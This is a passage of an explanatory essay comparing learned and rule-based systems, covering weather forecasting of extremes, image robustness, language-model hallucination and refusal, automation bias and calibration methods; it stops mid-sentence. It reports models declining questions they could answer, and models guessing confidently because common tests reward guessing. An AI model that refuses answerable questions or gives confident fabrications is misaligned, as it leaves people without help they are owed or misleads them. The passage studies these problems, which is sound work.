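This experiment separates two kinds of event that people often call unprecedented. A strong storm in a new ocean combines a familiar kind of storm with an unfamiliar place. A storm stronger than any in the training data is outside the range of that data. FourCastNet partly handled the first kind but failed on the second, and a test of average accuracy would not have revealed the failure.

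Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that learned models predicted too few record-breaking events and made them too mild, compared with the leading European physics-based model. Several replies followed within months. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how the forecasts are scored.

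Suppose that on certain days the temperature has a 30 percent chance of reaching a record 42 °C and a 70 percent chance of reaching 36 °C. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast the mean, 37.8 °C. Another model forecasts 42 °C every time. Over all these days, the average squared error is 7.6 for the mean forecast and 25.2 for the 42 °C forecast. But if researchers count only the days when the record fell, the 42 °C forecast has no error and the mean forecast is 4.2 degrees too low. Zhang and colleagues looked at events that did occur, which favours a model that predicts extremes more often. Scores that penalise false alarms more heavily than misses generally favour the learned models.

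The 30 percent is more useful than either number to a city planning for a heatwave. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects each model's consistent over- and underestimates before comparing how much information its forecasts contain. Two learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, performed best in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds.

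Newer learned models directly produce a range of possible outcomes. *Beyond the record* found that these models beat leading physics-based systems for most of the variables and forecast lengths it examined, even when conditions exceeded local records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that they missed far fewer heat records than the European system. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three such models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational form outperformed the physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide.

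These replies answer the claim that learned models generally fail on records. They don't overturn the experiment on missing storms, because a local record can still be within the range of the training data. A record temperature for Canada is ordinary in Iraq, and a global model is trained on data from both. Sun and colleagues found evidence of this in the storm that flooded Dubai in 2024. Its rainfall was about twice the heaviest in the training data for that region, but GraphCast forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead. The researchers concluded that the model had learned from similar storms elsewhere, and they found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

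### Blurred photographs, new photographs and sketches

Image recognition has no comparable contest, since hand-written programs stopped competing long ago. Its tests compare learned systems with one another and show how quickly performance falls as pictures change. Most of these tests start from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog, snow and digital noise, to the test photographs at five strengths each. For each kind, they divided the sum of a network's error rates at the five strengths by the same sum for AlexNet, a 2012 network. The network's score is the average of these 15 ratios, and lower is better.

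The later network ResNet-50 got a better score, 77 percent, because it was more accurate on all photographs, clean or damaged. Damage hurt it about as much as it hurt AlexNet. In round numbers, damage raised ResNet-50's error rate by 37 points, from 24 to 61 percent, and AlexNet's by 35 points, from 44 to 79 percent.

Networks can also lose accuracy on undamaged photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test, ImageNetV2, by collecting 10,000 new photographs and following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones. Their ranking stayed nearly the same, so researchers had not simply tuned them to the old test. The result was very sensitive to how the photographs were chosen, and the loss disappeared when Recht and colleagues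 used only those that most people readily matched to the category. The drop came from a difference too subtle for the researchers to notice when they collected the photographs.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was an exception to this pattern. It learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, without training specifically on ImageNet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with a ResNet that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2 percent. On ImageNetV2, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent for the ResNet and 70.1 percent for CLIP, and on sketches it fell to 25.2 and 60.2 percent. Since both models started from the same score, CLIP's smaller drops were a real gain in robustness, unlike the difference between AlexNet and ResNet-50.

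The remaining question was whether CLIP had learned to recognise a dog however it is depicted, or had just seen many sketches of dogs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training CLIP models only on natural photographs filtered from a large web collection. It found that a significant part of CLIP's performance came from training examples in the same style as the test images. Sketches are a change of style for a network trained on ImageNet, but many large image models have trained on millions of pictures that aren't photographs, so the older tests mostly fall within the range of their training data. This benefits people who use these models on ordinary pictures, but it also means that high scores on those tests are no longer much evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar ones.

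### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test performance on unfamiliar problems directly. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent.

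Eight months later, two models had closed most of the gap on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

These models worked out the rules of games nobody had described to them, which is hard to reconcile with Thompson's premise that reliable judgement requires a complete description in advance. This also takes more than recognising a sketch, because the player must guess how the game works, test the guess and drop it if it fails.

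The games are unfamiliar, but they were designed to be solvable, with consistent rules and a goal that people can discover. A player can press a button to see what happens, and a wrong guess loses only a few moves. The officers at NORAD could not experiment with the moonrise over Greenland. Developers also had months after the test became public to improve their models on games of this general type. The rise in scores therefore reflects both better reasoning about new problems and greater familiarity with the format, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. The scores also depend on the software people wrote around the model, since a change of setup raised one model's score from 70.3 to 100 percent.

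### How far from the data?

Within the range of their training data, learned systems have a clearer advantage when the input is raw sound or images, because people recognise words and objects easily but can't write down how they do it. The advantage is smaller when the input is a short list of positions and speeds, because someone can write a formula that covers all their possible values. Learned planners didn't outperform one such formula on routine driving until the mid-2020s.

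How well a learned system handles new combinations of familiar things depends largely on whether it has learned the parts separately. GraphCast could apply what it had learned about storms elsewhere to Dubai. The self-play planner had learned to drive among copies of itself, and did much worse among drivers with other habits. Hand-written software similarly depends on whether its rules cover the new situation. The equations of the atmosphere apply anywhere, while PDM-Closed's rules let it follow any lane but not leave one.

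A learned system's good performance within the range of its data is little reason to trust it beyond that range. FourCastNet's global accuracy was the same whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. Beyond the data, a hand-written system is a better choice if it rests on a theory that still holds, as physics does in a stronger storm. An expert's rules of thumb give no such assurance, because they also come from past cases. It can also be hard to tell beforehand whether a case falls outside the training data. Dubai's rainfall was far outside the local record, and only an analysis after the storm showed that the model had, in effect, been trained on something similar.

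## Did learning replace visible failures with silent, confident ones?

Learning did turn many visible failures into silent ones, but rule-based systems also often gave wrong answers without any warning. Between 2020 and 2023, plausible wrong answers largely replaced unusable output in language models. Some models from 2025 and 2026 have partly reversed this by declining many of the questions they would otherwise get wrong. People still find it hard to catch the remaining errors.

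### How visible were the old failures?

MYCIN failed visibly when it rejected the name of an unknown bacterium, but it gave no sign of error when it recommended a dangerously incomplete treatment for cholera. The warning system at Thule also gave no sign of error when it raised its highest alarm for the moon. These cases can't show whether visible or silent failures were more common, but Michalski's test on soybean diseases allows a rough count. Of the 96 failures by the expert's hand-written rules, about 89 (93 percent) were silent, meaning that the rules put a wrong disease first.

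The learned rules produced only about 8 failures, all of them silent. The share of failures that were silent rose from 93 to 100 percent, while the number of silent failures fell by nine tenths. The learned rules are therefore much better for someone who acts on the first diagnosis, but worse for someone who waits for the program to signal trouble. The share and the number also diverge for language models, and much of the disagreement about whether those models have become less reliable comes from using different measures.

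The soybean program ran on recorded cases rather than in real work. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program was designed to do the reasoning while technicians supplied the data it requested. In practice, technicians faced incomplete instructions and situations outside the program's competence, and they had to recover from errors. This took considerable knowledge and active involvement, which the design had not assigned to them. The study suggests that rule-based programs seemed to fail visibly partly because skilled users noticed the problems.

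### From unusable output to plausible answers

No experiment has counted silent errors on one task as systems moved from hand-written rules to modern networks. The closest test, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), compared older learned systems with newer ones. It covered 32 language models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. Some were raw models, which had learned only to continue text. Developers had tuned the others to follow instructions, many of them using human ratings of their answers.

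The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, and name the largest city within a given distance of another. They also answered science questions, from basic to graduate level, and carried out small office tasks, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings, collected about 4.2 million answers, and sorted them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response could be a refusal, an excuse, or text that did not answer the question.

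Larger and tuned models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. But the tuned models gave wrong answers markedly more often than the raw ones, because correct answers rose by less than avoidance fell. Nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models, each with a raw and a tuned version that shared the same initial training, helped separate the effect of tuning from that of size. Among the raw models, larger ones also gave considerably more wrong answers than smaller ones.

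Zhou and colleagues summarised the change with a ratio:

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" reports that the share of failures that were wrong answers rose steeply. It calls the models increasingly "ultracrepidarian", a word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

Whether this makes a model less reliable depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose that out of 100 questions an old model gets 20 right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a new one gets 60 right, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong. The share of failures that are wrong answers rises from 30/80, or 38 percent, to 38/40, or 95 percent. But the new model is right in 61 percent of the answers it gives, compared with 40 percent for the old one. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts *k* points, the old model scores 20 − 30*k* and the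 new one 60 − 38*k*. The new model is better if *k* is less than 5, which is probably the case for an anagram but not for a drug dose.

The errors would also do less harm if people could predict where they would occur. Zhou and colleagues had people estimate how hard the questions were, and found that models made more errors on the questions people considered hard but were barely more likely to avoid answering them. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. A person who gets a hard sum right will probably get an easy one right too, but a model that adds 50-digit numbers might fail when someone types "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed with "3913 + 92 =".

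Most of the early models' avoidance in this study was output that nobody could read as an answer. It gave no sign that the model had recognised a limit, so people credit these models with too much when they describe the study, as they often do, as showing that refusals gave way to wrong answers. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" likewise meant only that a name was missing from the program. Tuned models more often avoided a question by saying they did not know, which Zhou and colleagues welcomed, but this happened too inconsistently to make up for the general fall in avoidance. Tuning thus removed an accidental warning and at first did little to replace it.

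### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Zhou and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models not to hesitate by penalising answers that looked uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave a more general explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

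Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model must have seen the date to know it. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about a fifth of further birthdays would be new to the model, which would have a 1 in 365 chance of guessing each one correctly. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model whose probabilities fit its training text well must, in this example, make errors at a rate of at least 20 percent, apart from some small corrections.

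The result doesn't apply to a system that gives up imitating its training text. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" points out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator and the reply "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Such a system is a rule set with an "otherwise" clause and, like other rule sets, has narrow coverage.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual tests work against this by rewarding guesses. Most of them give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, which beats 0 however small *p* is. Guessing a birthday at random, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for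 admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

They proposed charging for mistakes and stating the charge in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this into *p*(1 − *t*) − *t*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats "I don't know" exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

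| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 70% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Stating the confidence threshold for answering matters, as does penalizing errors. If graders keep the penalty secret, a model that often abstains does best when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains does best when it is low. If they state it, one model can adapt and do best at every threshold, provided its confidence is a reasonable guide to how often it is right.

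The arithmetic shows the best strategy for maximizing a test score. How far it explains real models depends on whether developers train them to do well on these tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a direct link between testing and training in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems used for both. Training on it rewards only a matching number, so declining to answer is never rewarded. The paper argues that the habit of always answering then carries over to other tasks, and cites work by Yin that links such training to hallucinations about software tools. If this is right, changing how a public test is scored would help most where its questions are also used for training.

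### Newer models decline more often

The newest models in the Nature study date from 2023, and none of them used tools or reasoned at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem still existed in late 2024, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how common it was.

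Results from *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, point the other way. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, whereas GPT-4 had declined almost none of Zhou's, although those were different questions. Two older models in the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each got 38.8 percent right. Llama answered 30 percent wrong and declined 31.2 percent, while Gemma answered 58.7 percent wrong and declined only 2.5 percent. By Zhou's ratio, 49 percent of Llama's failures and 96 percent of Gemma's were silent, a difference that a test counting only correct answers would miss.

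A model that declines half of all questions may be declining some it could have answered. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates warranted refusals from unwarranted ones by mixing questions that a model should answer with questions that it should decline. Llama-3-8B declined only 11 percent of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3-8B declined all of them, but it also declined 36 percent of the questions it should have answered. The later Qwen3.5-9B handled the choice better, scoring 92 percent for warranted refusals and refusing only 6 percent of the questions it should have answered. It still got only 48 percent of those right, so many of its answers were wrong. Such large differences between models of similar size suggest that silent errors depend on training choices as well as on how much a model knows.

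The largest regular measurement comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), has 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is essentially Zhou's ratio, the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in early November among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. If it got exactly 45 out of 100 right, a rate of 4.2 percent would mean about 2 wrong answers and 53 refusals. In Zhou's study, nearly all of GPT-4's failures were wrong answers.

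The tests behind this apparent complete reversal used different conditions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints the prompt from the newer test, in which the model was told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues asked ordinary questions without such an invitation, as most people do. The newer result therefore shows that a model can decline to answer when told to, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

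The rate can also mislead when read alone, as the soybean test showed. On 100 questions, a model that gets 95 right and 5 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, while one that gets 10 right and declines the rest has a rate of zero. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the same test in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they answered the remaining questions wrongly or declined them.

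One popular ranking now scores a wrong answer below a declined one. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that accuracy on this test would count for 10 percent of its overall index, and avoiding hallucinations for 5 percent. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and declines the rest. If the index simply adds weighted percentages, one more correct answer adds 10/100 = 0.1 points. One wrong answer subtracts 5/50 = 0.1 points, because the penalty is spread over the 50 questions the model did not know. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only above 50 percent confidence, the same threshold as Kalai's rule with *t* = 0.5. This penalty is too mild for a hospital to accept for dosing, but ordinary grading had no penalty for wrong guesses.

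### When nothing seems doubtful

Letting a model decline to answer helps only if it has some indication that it might be wrong. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises their accuracy on many problems but may also make their errors harder to spot. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models assigned a higher probability to their chosen option when they reasoned first than when they answered directly, especially when that option was wrong.

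*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring in the question. The written reasoning matched the reference solution in 57.9 percent of responses without the red herring and 45.9 percent with it. The responses were still coherent and included explanations, so readers could not tell from their form that the reasoning had gone wrong. Models that reason in different ways lost about the same accuracy, but they differed in how consistently they repeated the corrupted answer. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the common check of asking it twice will falsely reassure the user, because the answers will agree.

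An answer can also be wrong because the world has changed. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots and search services before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which used questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or incorrect fact. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9 percent of the answers could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

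Anthropic reported, in an account of its own election safeguards, that two of its Claude models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of a set of midterm questions. A search should help with a deadline that changed after training, but only if the model finds the right page and reads it correctly. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), published in Time in September, covered a separate study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. The two studies reported different averages, but both found the problem in services that voters were already using.

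Failures that users could see were common in the same test. When researchers asked a set of voting questions in English and Spanish, 32 percent of the Spanish responses were a refusal, an error message or nothing, compared with 14 percent of the English ones.

Hand-written programs are just as prone as learned ones to one type of silent error, the outdated answer. If the owner of a rule-based voting guide forgot to update it, the guide would print last year's deadline with no warning. Its advantage is that the owner could find and correct the date in a minute, and would know that the correction had worked.

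### Right answers for the wrong reason

A learned system can also be silently unreliable while its answers are still correct. This can happen through shortcut learning, in which the system relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't dependably connected to it. The network in the tank story, which recognised the weather, is a fictional example.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from different American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers found that a network could identify almost perfectly which of these places an image came from.

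The researchers measured performance by the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. Guessing achieves 0.5. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient achieved 0.861 without examining the lungs at all. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. A hospital that bought the network because of the 0.931 score would have gotten worse performance than it expected, and individual results would not have shown why.

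The network can use where an image came from to help predict pneumonia, since patients at one hospital really were more likely to have it. But that clue carries no useful information about patients at a third hospital, where the network still produces a probability in the usual form. As with the photographs in the tank story, testing on images held back from the original hospitals would not have exposed this problem.

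Rule sets could fail as silently as networks while running, but a shortcut in them was easier to find by inspection, provided the set was small enough for someone to read. Marion Edwards found the contradiction about rainfall in the soybean rules by reading them, even though a program had learned one of the two sets. A rule that raised the probability of pneumonia for everyone at Mount Sinai would look odd to any doctor who read it. In a network, the same shortcut is spread over many fitted numbers, and Zech and colleagues needed data from several hospitals to reveal it.

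### Who catches the error?

An error does no harm if the person who receives it notices in time. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Participants reliably caught errors only in easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is straightforward. On harder questions they often accepted wrong answers, even though they could tell the questions were hard. Most were not experts, so specialists might have done better.

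*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
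|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares bad advice with good advice, so the drop in accuracy includes both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. A real product would also have to be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, which would reduce the number of harmful suggestions but might make readers less watchful.

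*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the harm from false AI marks, because its nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 23 percent of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63 percent when they worked alone. The figure fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced ones. With only 30 readings per group and condition, these percentages are rough, but the drop among inexperienced readers is too large to ignore. The task may help explain the experts' better result, since a false mark points to a place on the scan where a skilled reader can look and see a harmless variation, whereas a wrong rating of a whole mammogram gives less to check.

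How researchers count over-reliance can also affect the result. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counts an answer as over-reliance whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees would presumably have made the same mistake without the AI.

Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may not protect them from its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after such a warning. It also describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers into errors on hard cases. A hospital could reasonably adopt such an assistant because it prevents more errors than it causes, but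 the errors it causes fall in the hard cases, where a second opinion matters most.

Errors also get past professionals outside medicine. Voss reported that a public list of American cases in which a court filing cited material invented by AI grew from about 200 cases to 1,598 in the year to June 2026. In one, the court imposed a penalty of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The rise partly reflects wider use of AI, so it doesn't show that models produce false citations more often than they used to. But these errors were unusually easy to check, because anyone with a legal database can look up whether a case exists.

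None of this depends on the advice coming from a learned system. The suggestions in the mammogram experiment came from the researchers, and doctors who trusted an expert system might have followed its mistakes in the same way. Language models may increase the risk because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

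## Can a learned system show that it is out of its depth?

Because people often accept plausible wrong answers, engineers have looked for ways to make a learned system warn users when it may be wrong. They can correct its stated confidence, compare the answers of several networks, check for unfamiliar inputs, or have the system return a set of possible answers instead of one. These methods catch many otherwise unnoticed errors when new cases resemble earlier cases with known answers. Their guarantees no longer hold in the situations that worried Thompson and Borning, because nobody has earlier cases of that kind with which to adjust the methods.

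### Correcting overconfidence

A well-calibrated system gets about 80 of every 100 answers right when its stated confidence is 80 percent. Networks often fall short of their stated confidence. The usual correction is temperature scaling, in which engineers use cases with known answers to choose the temperature:

1. Keep some examples with known answers out of training.
2. Run the finished network on them and record its scores for every possible answer.
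3. Find the temperature that makes the resulting probabilities fit the known answers best.
4. Divide the scores by that temperature in every new case.

Suppose a network that chooses between two classes is 95 percent confident about every held-out example but gets only 80 percent of them right. A confidence of 95 percent corresponds to a lead of 2.94 for the chosen class, and 80 percent to a lead of 1.39. The best temperature is therefore 2.94 / 1.39, or about 2.1. Dividing the lead by this temperature lowers the network's confidence to 80 percent, which matches its accuracy.

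As the example with *x* = 20 showed, though, a single temperature can't pick out an unfamiliar case that the network had scored highly.

### Comparing several networks

An ensemble can lower the confidence for an individual case. Engineers train several networks on the same examples, starting each from different random numbers, and average their probabilities. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on those examples, but much less so on other cases. If three networks give class A probabilities of 98, 90 and 22 percent, the average is 70 percent, and the disagreement is a reason to hand the case to a person.

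Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learned from the same data. In the tank story, ten networks would probably all have learned to recognise the weather. Parnas had the same worry about backup software, which helps only if its failures are independent of the main software's.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested both methods and several others as inputs became less familiar. They distorted two collections of photographs, one of them ImageNet, in 16 ways at five strengths. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Temperature scaling did well on mildly distorted pictures, but its calibration error grew significantly as the distortion increased. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortion,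 and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the size of a single network did not help in the same way.

Pictures of things outside the training categories were harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Most of the methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence.

Image models have since improved in this respect. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the calibration of recent models stayed stable under severe distortion, while that of older models got much worse. The recent models were even better calibrated on some photographs with real-world changes than on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This can happen if a model is underconfident on ordinary pictures. A model with 70 percent confidence and 80 percent accuracy becomes perfectly calibrated if its accuracy drops to 70 percent and its confidence stays the same.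 But it would make more mistakes, and a further drop in accuracy would leave it overconfident.

Success on artificial distortions doesn't always carry over to real changes. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that AugMix, which trains networks on heavily altered pictures, gave good calibration on artificial distortions but poor calibration on a collection of real ones. The paper's own method reduced the average calibration gap to 2.36 percentage points on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. That is an impressive result, but the new hospital's slides showed the same kind of tissue and posed the same question as the training data, so it isn't evidence of how the method would handle a slide of something outside the network's list of answers.

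### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the system's answers. It scores how unfamiliar each input seems, and the system withholds its answer if the score is above a threshold. For a single measurement, the score could be its distance outside the range of the training data. For photographs, most detectors get the score from the classifier itself. Some use the classifier's uncertainty. Others measure how far the numbers a photograph produces inside the network are from those the training examples produced.

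Li, Lu and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor distance inside the network measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier may be unsure whether a blurred photograph shows a dog or a wolf, even though it has seen thousands of both. It can also give a confident answer for an unfamiliar object, as the theorem about inputs far from the data showed for one kind of network. Distance is unreliable too, because a network learns whatever features help separate its classes. A cat-and-dog classifier might therefore place a fox close to the dogs.

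Li and colleagues concluded that some of the resulting errors are irreducible. Larger models, more data, combining the two scores and training on sample outliers did not fix the mismatch. Models that estimate how probable an input is were not a complete solution either, and have fundamental limitations of their own. Detectors can still catch many unfamiliar inputs, but a detector's failure to flag an input is not good evidence that the input is familiar.

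### A set of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, described a procedure that works with any trained classifier. With 99 calibration cases and an allowance of 10 percent for errors, it runs as follows:

1. Collect 99 cases with known answers that played no part in training.
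2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right answer. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For *n* cases and an error allowance α, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, work out the score that each possible answer would have if it were right, and return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

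If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the program returns every answer with a probability of at least 15 percent. If it assigns an X-ray probabilities of 55 percent for pneumonia, 30 percent for heart failure, 10 percent for a tumour and 5 percent for no disease, it returns pneumonia and heart failure. For a clearer X-ray with 97 percent for pneumonia, it returns only pneumonia. A doctor can see from the size of the set how doubtful the case is.

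The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. If all 100 cases come from the same source and there are no ties, the new case's score for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 old scores. In 90 of those positions it is below the cut-off, so the set includes the right answer.

The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are random, but the sets would then have to be too large to be useful. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 5 percent of patients had a rare condition and the set missed it every time, the program could still reach 90 percent overall by including the right answer for 94.7 percent of everyone else. Angelopoulos and Bates noted that the simple version tends to fall below the guaranteed rate on hard groups and exceed it on easy ones. A hospital can calibrate each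 group separately if it has enough cases of each.

Engineers can set a detector's threshold in the same way, by scoring 99 ordinary inputs for unfamiliarity and raising an alarm for any new input that scores above the 90th smallest. This guarantees that at most 10 percent of ordinary inputs will cause a false alarm, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss. A detector that scored inputs at random would meet the guarantee and miss about 90 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

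### When new cases come from somewhere else

The proof fails if the new case doesn't come from the same source as the calibration cases, because its score is then no longer equally likely to take any rank among theirs. A conformal version of the warning program at Thule, calibrated on echoes from missiles and noise, would fail this way when the moon rose. It would give an attack a probability of 99.9 percent, as in the earlier calculation, and with a cut-off of 0.85 it would return the single answer "attack". No cut-off could have put the moon in the set, because it wasn't one of the program's possible answers.

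Angelopoulos and Bates described a fix for a milder problem, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input doesn't. For example, engineers might calibrate a program on morning photographs and use it in the afternoon. They weight each case by how much more common that kind of input has become, so an input that is now three times as common gets a weight of 3. If the 99 calibration cases have an average weight of 1 and a new input has a weight above 11, that input makes up more than 10 percent of the total weight. No cut-off among the old scores is then high enough, so the program returns every possible answer.

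That would show the system's ignorance, which is roughly what the critics of warning systems wanted from a machine. But someone has to supply the weights, which requires knowing how common each kind of input will be under the new conditions. A hospital can estimate this from a few weeks of its own patient data, but nobody could have estimated it for a nuclear war.

Slow drift is easier to handle. A further theorem limits how much of the guarantee is lost, using a distance between the old source and the new one that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If all 99 calibration cases count equally and each came from a source at a distance of 0.05, the guaranteed hit rate falls from 90 percent to

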